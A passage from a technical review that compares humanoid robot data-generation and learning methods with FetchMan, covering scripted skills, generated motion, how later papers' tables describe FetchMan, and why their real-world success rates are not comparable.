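*HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) also multiplies human demonstrations, and Wu and colleagues note that it plans the walking separately from the handling. Its benchmark has nine simulated G1 tasks, some of which need both arms or the whole body. It is designed to test the transition between walking and handling, where a small error in the robot's position can put the object out of reach. FetchMan's copied policy had the same problem when it began to reach too early.

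### Composing scripted skills

Of these methods, *HuScale* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes data in the way most similar to FetchMan, because people or software specify the behavior and it needs no recordings of human motion. It builds tasks from small reusable skills, such as opening a drawer. Each skill stores where parts of the robot's body should be relative to the object at a few key moments, along with the timing and hand commands. Setting up a skill by hand took 7.3 minutes on average.

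To make a demonstration, the program arranges a scene, plans a walking route and works out the body positions for each skill in turn. A trained controller then performs the whole motion in simulation, and the program keeps the attempts that succeed. Seven skills can be combined into tens of tasks. FetchMan's controller has a single sequence that ends with lifting the object, so a new task would require new code.

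HuScale generated up to 683 demonstrations an hour, or 8.6 hours of robot motion, on one consumer graphics processor, an NVIDIA RTX 4090. At its stated rate, FetchMan's generator makes about 6,000 episodes an hour, or about 26 hours of motion, on a different processor. But a fetch takes about 16 seconds, while HuScale's demonstrations average 45 seconds and include squatting, opening drawers and pressing a pedal with one foot.

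Cai and colleagues trained their policy by imitation alone, without a reinforcement learning stage. Unlike FetchMan's policy, it receives a history of images and body measurements, as well as part of the movement it planned last time. These inputs should help it track which step of the task it has reached. On a real G1, it put a box in place in 8 of 10 trials, completed a bedside cabinet task in 7 of 10 and used a pedal bin in 4 of 10. Some failures came from misjudged distances, and others from motors that overheated while the robot crouched or stood on one leg, a problem that FetchMan's short task mostly avoids.

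GPT-6 Astra also set up 41 of HuScale's skills in under two hours. But when it produced demonstrations from start to finish, Cai and colleagues needed 325 minutes to get 50, compared with 4.4 minutes using skills that were already set up. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra's demonstrations with those from their own program, training a policy on 100 per task from each source. In real trials with the banana and the hat, the policy trained on GPT-6 Astra's demonstrations succeeded in 4 of 40, and the other succeeded in 17.

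GPT-6 Astra therefore seems more useful for choosing key poses and contacts, while planners and controllers compute the motion. Developers could extend FetchMan to new tasks in the same way.

### Generated motion and ready-made skills

VLK gets its behavior from a learned motion generator. According to Cai and colleagues, this generator combines general models of movement with an interaction generator trained on demonstrations converted to the robot's body. VLK's training images come from reconstructed scenes. Yang and colleagues say it is mainly used to carry single objects. A motion generator can produce more varied movement than FetchMan's script, but training it requires recordings of people handling objects.

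HomeBody, mentioned earlier as a way to handle failed grasps, uses a vision-language model to combine existing skills for a new job instead of training a new policy. A long job therefore needs no demonstrations of its own, but the robot can only do what the existing skills allow.

### How later papers describe FetchMan

Zero-HLM, SUGARv2 and HuScale each include FetchMan in a table of related methods. Each table marks it as needing no human demonstrations or as transferring directly to a real robot, depending on which of these the table covers. The tables also show overlapping limitations: FetchMan does not control the whole body as one unit, open doors or drawers, or use its feet to handle objects. SUGARv2's table also marks FetchMan's pipeline as not reusable across tasks. That is fair if a task means something like opening a door, though the same pipeline produced data for many kinds of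 object.

In each table, the paper's own method has the best mark in every column. No table has a column for the number or variety of training scenes, which is FetchMan's main strength. The tables help identify what FetchMan cannot do, but they are a poor basis for an overall judgment.

Yang and colleagues also write that VIRAL and FetchMan rely on task-specific rewards, while Rayyan and colleagues stress that FetchMan uses a single success signal. Both are right in a sense. FetchMan's reward is task-specific because it checks for a successful fetch, and a robot learning to close a drawer would need a different check. But unlike VIRAL's developers, FetchMan's developers didn't have to divide the task into stages and tune a reward for each.

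Grouping the two systems together is still misleading, because Yang and colleagues' remark is about how methods generate data, and FetchMan generates its demonstrations without a reward. It uses the reward only in further training of the policy that learned to copy them. Zero-HLM also needs a success test for every task to decide which simulated attempts to keep, and that test contains much the same information as FetchMan's reward. The description in *HuScale*, "scripted control with privileged state", is more accurate. Most of FetchMan's task-specific work went into that script.

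### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

| System | Real-world task | Success | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIRAL | Place and pick up objects at two tables | 54 of 59 | One task repeated continuously |
| DoorMan | Open a door and walk through | 83% | Doors that look unlike those in training |
| SUGARv2 | Five pickup and carrying tasks | 38 of 50 | Separate policy for each task |
| FetchMan | Walk to a bowl and pick it up | 22 of 30 | Rooms not used in training |
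| DemoHLM | Seven tasks | 25 of 35 | Separate program locates the object |
| Zero-HLM | Three tasks with several steps | 40 of 60 | Simulated copy of the room used in training |
| HuScale | Three tasks with several steps | 19 of 30 | Stereo camera on a replacement head |

The order of this table is almost no guide to which method is best. VIRAL's robot repeated one task at the same two tables, while FetchMan's had to work in unfamiliar rooms. Zero-HLM's robot had to complete several steps in a row, and a mistake in any of them counted as a failure. The robots also had different hands and cameras.

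The same method can get very different scores in different tests. VIRAL's learning method succeeded 92% of the time on its own real-world task but averaged 39.6% on SUGARv2's simulated tasks. GR00T N1.7 averaged 69.7% on Zero-HLM's three simulated tasks and 23.4% on SUGARv2's five. The training data also differed, and both low scores come from SUGARv2, which was comparing these methods with its own. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully.

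A fair comparison would need the same tasks, scenes and robot for every method. Zero-HLM, SUGARv2 and HuScale discuss FetchMan but run their comparisons against other systems. Several benchmarks could serve, including the nine tasks in *HumanoidMimicGen*, the three in Zero-HLM, and SIMPLE (simulation-based policy learning and evaluation). SIMPLE's data generator, like FetchMan's, combines planned arm movements with scripted walking.

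FetchMan could not enter Zero-HLM's benchmark without changes, because the benchmark requires 66 numbers per command, including 64 that encode a whole-body movement, and FetchMan's policy outputs 15. The fruit basket task also requires both arms and a foot. It is also somewhat uncertain how well the benchmark predicts real results. On the banana task, a policy trained on real data did slightly better in the real room than one trained on simulated data (8 of 20 against 7 of 20), but worse in simulation (31 of 100 against 39 of 100). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

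Bringing the other methods to FetchMan-Bench would be easier, since it has fixed starts and a task that needs only one arm. Someone could train a teacher by reward in FetchMan's scenes, then have a student copy it with DAgger, using the same cameras and 15-number commands as FetchMan's policy. Comparing the student with FetchMan's policy would show whether a learned teacher produces a better policy than a script does. The main obstacle may be computation, since VIRAL's student trained in about 65,000 simulations at once, and furnished houses presumably take much more computation to simulate than two tables.
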